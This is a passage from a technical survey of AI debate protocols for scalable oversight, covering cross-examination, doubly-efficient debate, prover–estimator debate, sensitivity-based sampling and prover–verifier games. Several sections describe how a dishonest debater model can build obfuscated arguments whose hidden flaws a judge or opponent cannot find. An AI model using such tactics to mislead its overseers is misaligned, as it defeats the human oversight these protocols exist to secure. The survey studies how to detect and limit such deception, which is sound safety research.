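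Suppose Alice says that a circuit with a billion gates outputs 0 on a certain input, and Bob says it outputs 1. Alice lists the value of every gate, which takes a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Bob then challenges one gate. Naming it takes 30 bits, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. The judge reads the name and three more bits, for the values of the gate and its two inputs, which makes 33 bits in all. If the gate is an OR gate and Alice listed its inputs as 0 and 1 but its value as 0, Bob wins.

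Cross-examination works because a false list must contain a visible error. If Alice's final value is wrong, her list has a first wrong value, counting in order from the inputs. Everything that feeds into that gate is right, so the gate's value contradicts its inputs, and Bob can name it. If Alice's list is correct, every value follows from its inputs, so Bob has no error to name.

Doubling the size of the circuit costs the judge one more bit, but it costs Alice another billion gate values, and Bob may have to evaluate all of them to find her error. A shorter transcript doesn't necessarily make the debaters' work easier. Suppose the circuit is a balanced tree of AND and OR gates, 30 layers deep, which also has about a billion gates. The debaters can walk down it from the output. If an AND gate outputs 0, at least one of its inputs is 0, so Alice points to that input. If an OR gate outputs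 1, at least one of its inputs is 1, so Bob points to that one. After 30 moves they reach a single bit of the question, and the judge has read 31 bits in all. The transcript is now only 30 bits long, but to choose the right branches the debaters may still have to evaluate most of the tree. (In a chain of a billion gates, this walk would take a billion moves, while cross-examination would still need only 33 bits.)

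Judging the previous section's debates about formulas also takes far less computation than playing them optimally. For a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 brackets, a circuit that checks the brackets needs about 12,000 gates, so the judge reads only 17 bits after cross-examination. Optimal play in such debates is still PSPACE-hard.

Debates in which the judge reads at most a · log₂ n bits can't decide anything beyond PSPACE/poly, because the judge's behaviour fits in a table of polynomial length. The judge can receive at most n^a different sequences of answers, so the table can list which bit it reads next after each one. The debaters can skip every round that the judge never reads, which leaves a debate of polynomial length.

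It would be hard to prove that any particular problem in NP needs much more reading than this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a lower bound of log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that the problem needs circuits with at least 8n gates, while the best lower bound they cite for an explicit problem is about 5n gates. All their results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they leave open what happens when that power is limited.

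### A flaw that neither side can find

Cross-examination relies on Bob being able to evaluate every gate himself. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe what can happen when a debater can't check the steps of an argument. In their tests with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions, new rules dealt with evasive answers and shifting definitions, but dishonest debaters could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

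Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. Fast tests can show that a number is composite without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that the answer is yes. The honest debater presents the result of such a test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

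1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two claims is false, but can't tell which. A debater who could always tell would be able to factor the number, because the smaller factor lies below its square root, and halving that range about 1,024 times would find it. No feasible way to do this is publicly known. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that the factoring record in September 2026 was 896 bits, compared with RSA-2048's 2,048. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), RSA-2048 also wasn't broken by the new AI research that led the US National Security Agency to urge a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

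The judge can't rule against a debater just because the opponent says there must be a mistake somewhere, since the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. The judge also can't rule for a debater just because the opponent fails to locate a mistake, since the false argument would then win. Spot checks are little help. If the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that each is empty, at most two of the claims are false, so a random check finds a false one with probability at most two in a million.

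The guarantee for unlimited debaters fails here. It relies on every false argument having a refutation, which an unlimited Bob can find by searching through everything he could say. A Bob who runs in polynomial time may be unable to find a refutation even though one exists. Writing the false argument about RSA-2048 takes seconds, but pointing to its flaw requires factoring the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a real debate. An honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than following the proof of a primality test, so failing to find a flaw means more in one case than in the other. They found no such difference in their physics debates. In the method they describe, a dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if it is wrong.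 The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong and ten such sub-claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024. The argument almost certainly contains a falsehood, but the debater doesn't know where it is and so can't reveal it under questioning.

Honest arguments can look much the same. One honest argument about physics had around 30 steps when less than half of it was written out, and an error in any of many steps could have undermined the conclusion. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to rule for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

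They conclude that we can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many errors to overturn it. If the debaters are limited to P, we can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems for which a prover can write down one proof and a randomised polynomial-time verifier can check it. They add that with enough computing power for that much checking, one could skip the debate, have both sides write out their full arguments and run a model trained to imitate a human checker over them.

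### What an honest debater can do in polynomial time

A debate can still improve on such a checker, because nobody has to trust the model's imitation of human judgement at the step where the debaters disagree. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* works out how much human judgement this takes. It defines a debate as "doubly efficient" if the side with the correct answer has a polynomial-time strategy that wins against every opponent, even one with unlimited computing power, and if the judge runs quickly and consults a person only a few times.

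The debate is about what happens when someone follows a fixed set of instructions. The paper's example is a plan for reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, which calls for human judgement. Let T be the number of steps needed to carry out the plan in full, S the amount of memory it uses, and l the length of each question to a person. The paper proves three main bounds, each up to a constant factor:

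| Type of debate | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's answers are fixed, debaters see everything | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| People's answers are fixed, judge and debaters can question copies | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| People's answers vary at random, judge and debaters can question copies | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers.

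The first bound uses the path game from an earlier section, in which the players repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation. For a computation with a million steps and 10,000 bits of memory, the judge reads about 20 descriptions of the memory, or about 200,000 bits.

The second bound comes from cross-examination. Alice writes out all T steps, including her predictions of what people would say, and Bob finds a false step by carrying out the same instructions himself. The judge asks a person at most one question. An unlimited Alice gains no advantage, because she can't reach a false conclusion without writing a false step, which Bob can recognise. An unlimited Bob can't find a false step in a correct transcript. Alice can't obfuscate, because the transcript contains the whole argument and Bob can check every step.

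The third bound covers questions on which people disagree. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, and the debaters draw an answer with that probability. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, so neither can control the draw. The answer is yes if the fractional part of the sum is at most the stated probability. If Alice says that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a certain caffeine study and Bob disagrees, he can stop the debate there. The judge then asks many people and rules for Alice if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

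Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation. Suppose a plan succeeds only if 1,000 independent checks all pass. The plan always succeeds if each check is certain to pass, but it succeeds only 37 per cent of the time if each passes with probability 0.999. A change of 0.001 in people's answers therefore changes the result by 0.63, so K is at least 632 and K² is at least about 400,000. Asking people about all 1,000 checks directly would take less human judgement. According to the paper, the protocol saves human judgement only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

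The constants are large even when K is small. In the published protocol, the judge collects 192 · d² · log 100 answers to the disputed question, where d is 150 · K rounded up. For K = 1, that is about 20 million answers. The number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, and a more careful analysis could probably reduce it, but the theorem as it stands is far from giving a practical way to supervise models with human raters.

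### Which questions this covers

If people's answers are fixed, the second bound covers every problem in P relative to the human-judgement oracle. By the simulation argument, deterministic polynomial-time debaters can't decide anything more, so the protocol reaches the limit with at most one question to a person.

In further theorems in the paper, Alice can begin with a witness, such as a plan or a proof, that she might not be able to find in polynomial time from the question alone. For example, if she knows the factors of a large number, she can state them, and the debate is then about whether their product is that number. This extends the results to NP relative to the oracle, and to MA if people's answers vary and K is small. These theorems don't contradict the simulation argument, because someone without the witness can't play Alice's side. The guarantee is weaker when Alice loses, since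 her witness may have been bad while a better one exists.

Competition between debaters is needed to keep the number of human judgements constant. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover system can do this for every computation. Suppose people answer 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the result depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd. A single prover can reverse the result by misreporting one answer, and the verifier can't rule this out without checking nearly all of them. In a debate, the opposing debater can point to the false answer, so the verifier needs to check only that one.

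Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers change. The verifier then needs on the order of 1/ε questions. For example, if a prover has to falsify at least 1 per cent of the answers to change the result, checking 300 at random would miss every false one only about 5 per cent of the time. They prefer to avoid debate because it requires two equally able models, at least one of which is truthful. Equal ability matters less in doubly-efficient debate, where the honest side can beat a far more powerful opponent as long as it can carry out the computation itself. But one model must still be truthful. The theorems show that an efficient honest strategy would win, but they don't show that training will find it.

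The honest debater also has to predict human judgement accurately on every question that comes up. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* acknowledges that this assumption may overestimate what AI systems can do, and leaves open whether approximate predictions would be enough. If Bob shares Alice's mistaken belief about what people would say at some step, he won't challenge that step, and the judge will never look at it.

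### When the full argument is too long to write

T is the length of an argument in which a person could check every step, and this can be much longer than the reasoning a model actually uses. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can often be justifiably confident of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check. The same could be true of a model that has learned reliable shortcuts from a vast amount of data.

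Brown-Cohen and Irving discuss this gap in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. Human judgement and a model's reasoning are both computations, so according to a widely held thesis about computers, either can simulate the other with at most a polynomial increase in time. But a polynomial increase can be enormous. If making the reasoning checkable by people cubes the number of steps, 10,000 steps of a model's reasoning become a trillion.

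The same growth appears when an argument branches. If each claim rests on q sub-claims, to depth d, there are q^d claims at the bottom, which Li and colleagues give as the time needed to explore the full tree. With ten sub-claims per claim and a depth of ten, that is ten billion claims, or a trillion tokens if each takes 100 tokens to justify. The judge checks only one claim, but both honest debaters have to work through them all. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) compare this to requiring a programmer to document every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

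Debate was supposed to avoid this work by following a single path through the tree. Suppose Alice's reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each would expand into 1,000 steps that a person could check. Writing out everything would take a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes her 1,000 steps and Bob picks one. Alice expands only that one, Bob picks one of the resulting steps, and a person checks it. Alice has written 2,000 steps in total.

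However, this brings back the obfuscated argument problem. Alice can choose 1,000 steps that neither debater knows how to evaluate directly, such as claims that RSA-2048 has no factor in a particular range, with one claim for each of 1,000 ranges. Bob knows that at least one step is false, but he has to expand them one after another to find it, which can take the full million steps. He can avoid this search only if he can already tell which steps are true.

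Brown-Cohen and Irving consider letting Bob show that Alice is claiming knowledge she doesn't have. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen, shows the product to a fresh copy of Alice and asks whether it has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently gives a wrong answer, Bob can reveal the factors and win. For this to work, Bob must be able to make up problems that look just like the disputed one but whose answers he knows. He can do that for factoring, but Brown-Cohen and Irving give an example based on a cryptographic hash function where it is infeasible. One commenter also points out that the copy could say "I don't know". Two later protocols, prover–estimator debate and the sensitivity-based protocol of Li and colleagues, instead restrict Alice to arguments that a few false sub-claims can't easily overturn.

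## Can a protocol make honest play cheap against every opponent?

Bob can beat an obfuscated argument without finding its false sub-claim. In prover–estimator debate, he only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of Alice's argument. Neither protocol covers true claims whose only supporting arguments are too easy to overturn.

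### Betting on sub-claims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate in June 2025. Their main theorem contained an error, which three further authors found and fixed in a revision of July 2026. In the corrected version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice answer a question and Bob state the probability that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She splits the claim into q sub-claims, with an agreed rule for drawing the conclusion from them.
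2. Bob gives a probability to every combination of truth values for the sub-claims.
3. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's distribution and applies the rule, which makes the claim true (1) or false (0). Alice and Bob settle a bet on the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and it becomes the next claim.

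After d rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim, and that verdict settles a final bet.

The earlier bets test whether Bob is consistent. If he says a claim is 90 per cent likely, but his probabilities for the sub-claims make it only 60 per cent likely, Alice wins 0.3 of the stake on average by saying his first figure was too high.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round and reach 1 in the final bet. Alice can also earn an opening reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). The protocol tosses a coin weighted by Bob's initial probability, and she gets the reward if the result matches her answer.

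The number ρ is a limit on how unstable Alice's argument may be. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most e in the probabilities of the individual sub-claims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ · e. For ρ = 4 and two rounds, the opening reward is 1/64 and the stakes are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Suppose Alice correctly answers yes. If Bob agrees, she earns 1/64. If he insists that the probability is 0, she loses this reward, but he now has a lie to maintain:

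- If he is honest about the sub-claims, the claim comes out true and Alice wins 1/16.
- If he makes the sub-claims fit his lie, stability forces him to be wrong by at least 1/4 on one of them. Alice picks that one. If he is honest in the next round, she wins a quarter of a stake of 1/4, which is again 1/16.
- If he keeps lying, he must be wrong by at least 1/16 on some sub-claim at the next level, and the human verdict costs him 1/16 of a stake of 1.

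Bob can make his errors smaller each round, but the stakes grow as fast as the errors shrink, so he gives up at least 1/16 to save 1/64.

The 2025 error was in the definition of stability, which limited how wrong Bob could be about each sub-claim given the answers to the earlier ones. Suppose a conclusion requires ten sub-claims, all of which are true. Bob can say that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He is wrong by only 10 percentage points about any single sub-claim, but under his distribution the conclusion is certain to be false. The old definition didn't cover this case, because Bob's distribution makes the tenth sub-claim certain to be false if the first nine are true. The corrected definition limits only the overall error on each sub-claim, and it gives this argument a ρ of 10.

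### When Alice lies

The same kind of distribution helps an honest Bob. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to its square root into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. Exactly one range does contain a factor, but neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives "prime" a probability of 0 and each of the ten statements a probability of 90 per cent, since exactly one is false. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the first bet. She can then pick a range and bet that 90 per cent is too low. Over many such numbers, she wins 0.1 of the stake nine times in ten and loses 0.9 of it once in ten, so her average gain is zero.

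Good probabilities are harder to find when Alice's argument is less symmetrical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a moderately large program can still produce them, by building Bob's strategy out of Alice's. The procedure fixes Alice's strategy, starts Bob with arbitrary probabilities, and searches for a test that distinguishes his probabilities from the true ones. A test is a small program that can use Alice's strategy. It succeeds if its average output on answers drawn from Bob's distribution differs by at least δ from its average output on the true answers. If such a test exists, the procedure shifts Bob's probabilities slightly to reduce the difference, then searches for another test.

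This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, a method that makes a small correction after each measurement of error. By a standard bound, the average difference over T corrections is at most 3√(2^q/T). Each correction follows a difference of at least δ, so there can be at most 9 · 2^q/δ² of them. For two sub-claims and δ = 0.1, that is at most 3,600 corrections. Alice's betting strategy amounts to a set of such tests, so once no test succeeds, she can't gain more than 2δ on average from any bet.

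Bob's final program replays all the corrections. Its size is of order q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question and η is the most that Alice can gain in total from the bets. Each step may query Alice's strategy, so this size measures Bob's effort relative to hers, however powerful she is. The bound is practical only for a handful of sub-claims, since going from two sub-claims to ten multiplies it by about 84 million. The opening reward matters only if η is smaller than it. For ρ = 4 and five rounds, η must therefore be below 1/4,096, which makes the factor 1/η² larger than 16 million.

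Nobody can run this construction, because each correction requires comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers. The proof only shows that a suitable program exists, much as the sparse-strategy theorem shows that short lists of good strategies exist. Training would have to find the program some other way.

If Alice can stably split a question into sub-claims that she can answer, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by playing honestly, whatever Bob does. For every strategy of Alice's, there is also a Bob of the size just described who limits her average payoff over all questions to c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly.

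Together these give a result about Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader (Alice) commits to a strategy and a follower (Bob) best-responds. In every such approximate equilibrium, Alice is wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of questions, where ε is a tolerance that covers η as well as the approximation in the equilibrium and the questions without suitable arguments. For ε = 0.01, she is wrong on less than 5 per cent. This bounds her average error over whatever distribution of questions the trainer uses. It doesn't identify the questions she gets wrong, and the payoff in a single debate doesn't reliably show who was right.

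Only the first part needs stability. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. Alice may lose when defending a true answer if she has no stable argument for it, but she gains nothing by making an unstable argument for a false one.

### Measuring sensitivity

Fractional block sensitivity turns out to be the same quantity as the corrected stability limit, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues show in their revision. To define it, take the truth values that Alice assigns to her sub-claims and the rule that draws the conclusion from them. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims such that reversing all of their truth values reverses the conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of at least 0, and make the total weight as large as possible:

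ρ = max Σ w(B), where for each sub-claim i the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

Suppose there are three sub-claims, all said to be true, and the conclusion follows if a majority are true. Any two sub-claims form a sensitive block. Each sub-claim belongs to two of the three pairs, so each pair can have weight 1/2, for a total of 3/2.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here, the dual gives a weight t(i) of at least 0 to each sub-claim instead of to each block:

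ρ = min Σ t(i), where for each sensitive block B the weights of the sub-claims in B add up to at least 1.

In the example, a weight of 1/2 on each sub-claim satisfies every constraint, and the total is again 3/2.

The first program gives Alice's best strategy for hiding errors. If she picks block B with probability w(B)/ρ and misreports the sub-claims in it, she misreports any given sub-claim with probability at most 1/ρ. The dual gives Bob's best strategy for looking for errors. If he picks sub-claim i with probability t(i)/ρ, his pick is in any given sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ.

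Theorists developed these ideas to study how few bits a randomised checker has to read. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) describes a checker that reads each bit of an input with probability equal to the bit's weight, and rejects if any bit it reads differs from the claimed input. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) credits Avishay Tal with proving by duality that the two programs have the same value.

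Li and colleagues illustrate the measure with an AI agent that has carried out a social science project. Alice claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if a majority of the 99 relevant published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 papers meet both conditions. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. The best weights are 1/17 for each of the 66 papers, which gives ρ = 66/17, or about 3.88. Li and colleagues round this up to 4. If Bob picks one of the 66 papers at random, he therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one that Alice has misreported.

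The rule and the margin make a large difference:

| Rule | Papers said to agree | False statements needed to overturn the claim | ρ | ρ^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 | 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Majority of 99 | 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 882 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 312.5 million |
| All 99 (AND) | 99 | 1 | 99 | 9.5 billion |

With a bare majority, or with a rule that requires every paper to agree (an AND), one false statement is enough to change the result, and Bob can do no better than check the papers one by one. But for an AND, he only has to do this when Alice says that it is true. If she says that it is false, she has to name a paper that disagrees, and Bob can check just that one, so ρ = 1.

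### Picking sub-claims at random

The protocol of Li and colleagues turns the dual program into a strategy for Bob. Alice first answers the question. At each level, she splits the current claim into q sub-claims and states whether each is true, and she loses if these statements don't imply her answer. Bob then calculates the sensitivity of the split, and Alice loses if it exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its dual weight, and Alice must defend what she said about it. After d levels, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if she described it correctly.

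If Alice's original answer is false, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d). Suppose she is defending a false answer at some level, and let B be the set of sub-claims she has misreported. B can't be empty, because if all her statements were correct, they would imply the correct answer. Reversing her statements about everything in B would make all her statements correct and so reverse the conclusion, which means B is a sensitive block. The dual weights in B therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob picks a sub-claim in B with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has to defend another false answer one level down. After d levels, with probability at least ρ^(−d), she has either already lost or is still defending a false answer, which the judge rejects.

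Bob never has to know which sub-claims are false or answer any of them. The bound of 1/ρ holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power and adapts each split to his earlier choices, because it applies separately to every split that passes the sensitivity check.

Suppose Alice supports each claim about a paper with 99 pieces of evidence, each of those with 99 more, and so on to a depth of five, always with two-thirds of them on her side. The tree has 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, leaves. With ρ = 4, one run takes one human judgement and catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4^5 = 1/1,024, so about 4,720 runs catch it with probability 99 per cent. Bob needs so few runs because Alice has to support a lie at the top with many lies at the bottom. Of the 66^5 (about 1.25 billion) leaves he might reach, at least 17^5 (about 1.4 million), or one in 882, must be false. The doubly-efficient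 protocol would need only one human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion leaves.

If q = 99 and ρ = 4, a tree with n^3.3 leaves takes on the order of n runs, so the saving is polynomial. There is no saving if every split is an AND that Alice says is true, because ρ then equals q.

If Alice's answer is true, she can win every run by answering truthfully, provided that she has a tree of sub-claims that stays within the limit and can answer every sub-claim in it. Whichever sub-claim Bob picks, her answer to it is true. In the example, she answers 495 sub-claims per run, or about 2.3 million over 4,720 runs.

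The sensitivity check could be a bottleneck, because the dual program has one constraint for each sensitive block and there can be nearly 2^q of these. For a majority vote, symmetry gives the answer immediately, but the calculation might be infeasible for an arbitrary rule on 99 sub-claims. Bob's objections are still easy to verify, because he can show that a split is too sensitive by listing at most q sensitive blocks whose weights add up to more than ρ.

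### Why fewer questions aren't enough

Li and colleagues prove their lower bound of about ρ^d questions to a black-box judge under assumptions that strongly favor the checking side. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole tree in advance, can talk to Alice as much as it likes, and can choose each question based on the earlier answers.

Suppose the judge's answers make Alice's claim true. We can construct a second judge whose answers make it false but who is hard to tell apart from the first. At the top of the tree, we pick a sensitive block B of sub-claims at random, with probability proportional to its weight w(B), so each sub-claim is in the block with probability at most 1/ρ. We do the same inside each chosen sub-claim and continue down to the leaves. The second judge reverses the first judge's answers at the chosen leaves, which reverses every chosen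 sub-claim above them and therefore the original claim. But any particular leaf changes with probability at most 1/ρ^d. If the checker asks m questions, it asks about a changed leaf with probability at most m/ρ^d, and otherwise it gets the same answers it would get from the first judge.

In the tree of papers, a checker that is right 99 per cent of the time with either judge must ask at least about 860 questions. The protocol's 4,720 runs are within a factor of six of that. The bound holds for this particular tree, not only for some worst case, so Alice can reduce the amount of checking needed only by finding a less sensitive argument. The bound applies only if each leaf has a different question, since one answer would settle a tree whose leaves all had the same question.

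The count includes any queries Bob makes to his own model of human judgement. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob checks every step with such queries, so the bound doesn't conflict with that protocol.

Additional structure in the judge's answers can get around the limit. Chen and colleagues show that if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, one query is enough to check a computation against a single prover limited to polynomial time. A database can be rewritten in this form, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that such methods will extend to human judgement, because someone would have to read the code behind that judgement. They leave open whether Bob could do better by exploiting the limits that also apply to Alice's computing power.

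### A fixed strategy or a moving target

Honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice in the sampling protocol, because on questions with suitable arguments it wins every run whatever Bob does. Li and colleagues also describe Bob's sampling as dominant, but this is only approximately true, and only when the protocol is repeated. In a single run, a Bob who knew that Alice always lied about the first sub-claim would do better to pick that one than to sample. Over thousands of runs, sampling almost certainly catches any false answer, so no other strategy can do much better.

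A trainer can therefore write Bob's strategy as ordinary code, or teach it to a model once, and doesn't need to change it when Alice changes. It works even if Alice is a far stronger model. In prover–estimator debate, Bob is the estimator and has a harder job. His probabilities only have to fool one particular Alice, and each correction in the proof responds to an error that this Alice could detect. If training gives her a new way to spot errors, Bob may start to lose with his old probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against something close to a best response. Irving adds, in a reply under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, that Bob has to know what Alice knows, which is plausible if they are copies of one model but not if she is much more capable.

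Both protocols reward honesty only slightly. For ρ = 4 and five levels, a lying Alice may lose only one run in 1,024 of the sampling protocol. In prover–estimator debate, honesty may earn her only 1/4,096 more than lying, compared with a stake of 1 on the final bet.

The one attempt so far to train prover–estimator debate with reinforcement learning failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, started both debaters from the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. The debaters argued about multiple-choice questions on long passages, and stronger language models judged the final claims. Training updated Bob, the follower, every iteration and Alice every five iterations. Bob learned from the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Over up to 100 iterations, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent and Alice's behaviour hardly changed.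 Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives at equilibrium don't carry over to gradient-based training. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the models lacked skills the theorem assumes. In a sample debate, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed near 50 per cent even though the passage was in the prompt. Feedback from the judge models was also noisy. The results show that small models don't learn the game from this kind of training, but they don't show whether a capable Bob could keep up with a capable Alice.

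### What the guarantees depend on

Neither protocol solves the hard games from the earlier sections quickly. Finding optimal play in public debates is still PSPACE-hard in general, and finding the best reply to a particular Alice could still require factoring RSA-2048. The sampling protocol avoids these problems because Bob needs only a guaranteed chance of catching a lie, and Alice has to win only on questions that she can answer, along with all their sub-claims. If she can do this in polynomial time, those questions are in P relative to the human-judgement oracle, so the PSPACE-hardness theorem does not apply to them.

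The restriction to questions that Alice can answer at every level of sub-questions may exclude much of what makes a powerful model useful. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes mentions Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing any translated texts. Such a model could translate a sentence correctly without having any sub-claims to support its translation.

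Many good arguments are also too sensitive to meet the stability condition. Barnes points out that it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The honest argument that RSA-2048 is composite relies on such a proof. Barnes says that prover–estimator debate doesn't solve the examples from the original post on obfuscated arguments, and that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. Those comments concern the 2025 definition of stability, but the corrected definition is no more favorable to long proofs, since a conclusion that needs 1,000 separate steps has ρ = 1,000.

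Gathering more evidence for each step isn't enough. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever each human judgement has enough independent evidence behind it, using majority votes to correct errors. That proof used the original definition, under which Bob's errors couldn't be concentrated. Suppose a conclusion needs ten claims to be true, and a vote among 99 pieces of evidence decides each one. Alice can say that all 990 pieces are favourable and reach a false conclusion by misreporting only 50 of them, all behind a single claim. Bob finds one of those 50 with probability 50/990, or about one in 20, compared with one in ten if he could check the ten claims directly. Redundancy helps when the conclusion would still hold if several of the claims failed.

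Both protocols also depend on the judge's answers at the leaves. In the theorems, the correct answer to a leaf question is whatever the judge would say, so an honest Alice can allow for the judge's predictable mistakes. But the debate then reaches the conclusion that follows from those mistakes. In the tree of papers, wrong judgements on 1.4 million leaves, or about one in 6,700, can reverse the conclusion if they fall in the worst places. Irving treats this as a separate problem from debate. The first question is whether the conclusion would be safe if people judged every leaf, and the second is whether debate training reaches that conclusion.

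Unpredictable mistakes cause trouble even when they are spread evenly. If the judge gets 1 per cent of leaf questions wrong at random, an honest Alice loses about 47 of 4,720 runs, and a lying Alice might lose only 52. Telling the two apart with 99 per cent confidence would take about 245,000 runs. It is better to put each leaf question to five people and take the majority answer, which reduces the error rate to about one in 100,000 if their mistakes are independent.

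A model that replaces those people has to be good enough at the task itself. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on code, logic and mathematics. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge, only when the judge's own ability was above a threshold.

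## How hard are prover–verifier games, where interests only partly conflict?

Unlike debaters, a prover and a verifier sometimes want the same outcome, so the minimax theorem doesn't cover their games. These games can have many equilibria with different payoffs, including some in which the verifier learns nothing from the prover. A trainer therefore has to find a good equilibrium, which can be harder than finding an arbitrary one.

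### A prover that always argues for "yes"

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, define the game for two neural networks. The prover receives a yes-or-no question and sends a message. The verifier receives both and outputs a probability q that the answer is yes. The verifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The prover's loss is −log q whatever the correct answer is, so the prover always does better when q is higher.

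Suppose a message raises q from 0.5 to 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, both players' losses fall by 0.85 if the correct answer is yes. If the correct answer is no, the prover's loss still falls by 0.85, but the verifier's rises by 2.32. The players cooperate on questions whose answer is yes and compete on the others, so the game is not zero-sum.

The verifier should be complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no. In one of the paper's tasks, a 10 × 10 image contains a small plus sign that is either red or blue, and the verifier can look at only part of the image. The prover argues for blue. If the plus is blue, the prover sends its position and the verifier sees it there. If the plus is red, the prover points to the most convincing patch it can find, and a sound verifier rejects it.

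With a fixed set of labelled examples, a prover–verifier game between two neural networks is a circuit game, up to rounding. A pure strategy is a setting of one network's weights, and the payoff circuit runs both networks on every example and averages their losses. A network with only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 pure strategies.

### Who commits first

Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players learn the question:

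| Order of events | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | – |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | – |
| Both players at once, then the question | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | The prover sends uninformative messages |
| Any of the four orders in which the verifier sees the question before choosing | No | The verifier picks a fixed answer |

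Their smallest counterexample shows why the prover shouldn't go first. The question is a random bit, the correct answer is "yes" if the bit is 1, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can either reveal the bit or always send a blank. If it commits to revealing the bit, the verifier's best reply is to believe it. The verifier then gives "yes" a probability of zero whenever the bit is 0, so the prover's average loss is infinite. If the prover commits to sending blanks, the verifier's best reply is to give "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is 1. The prover therefore sends blanks, and the verifier learns nothing.

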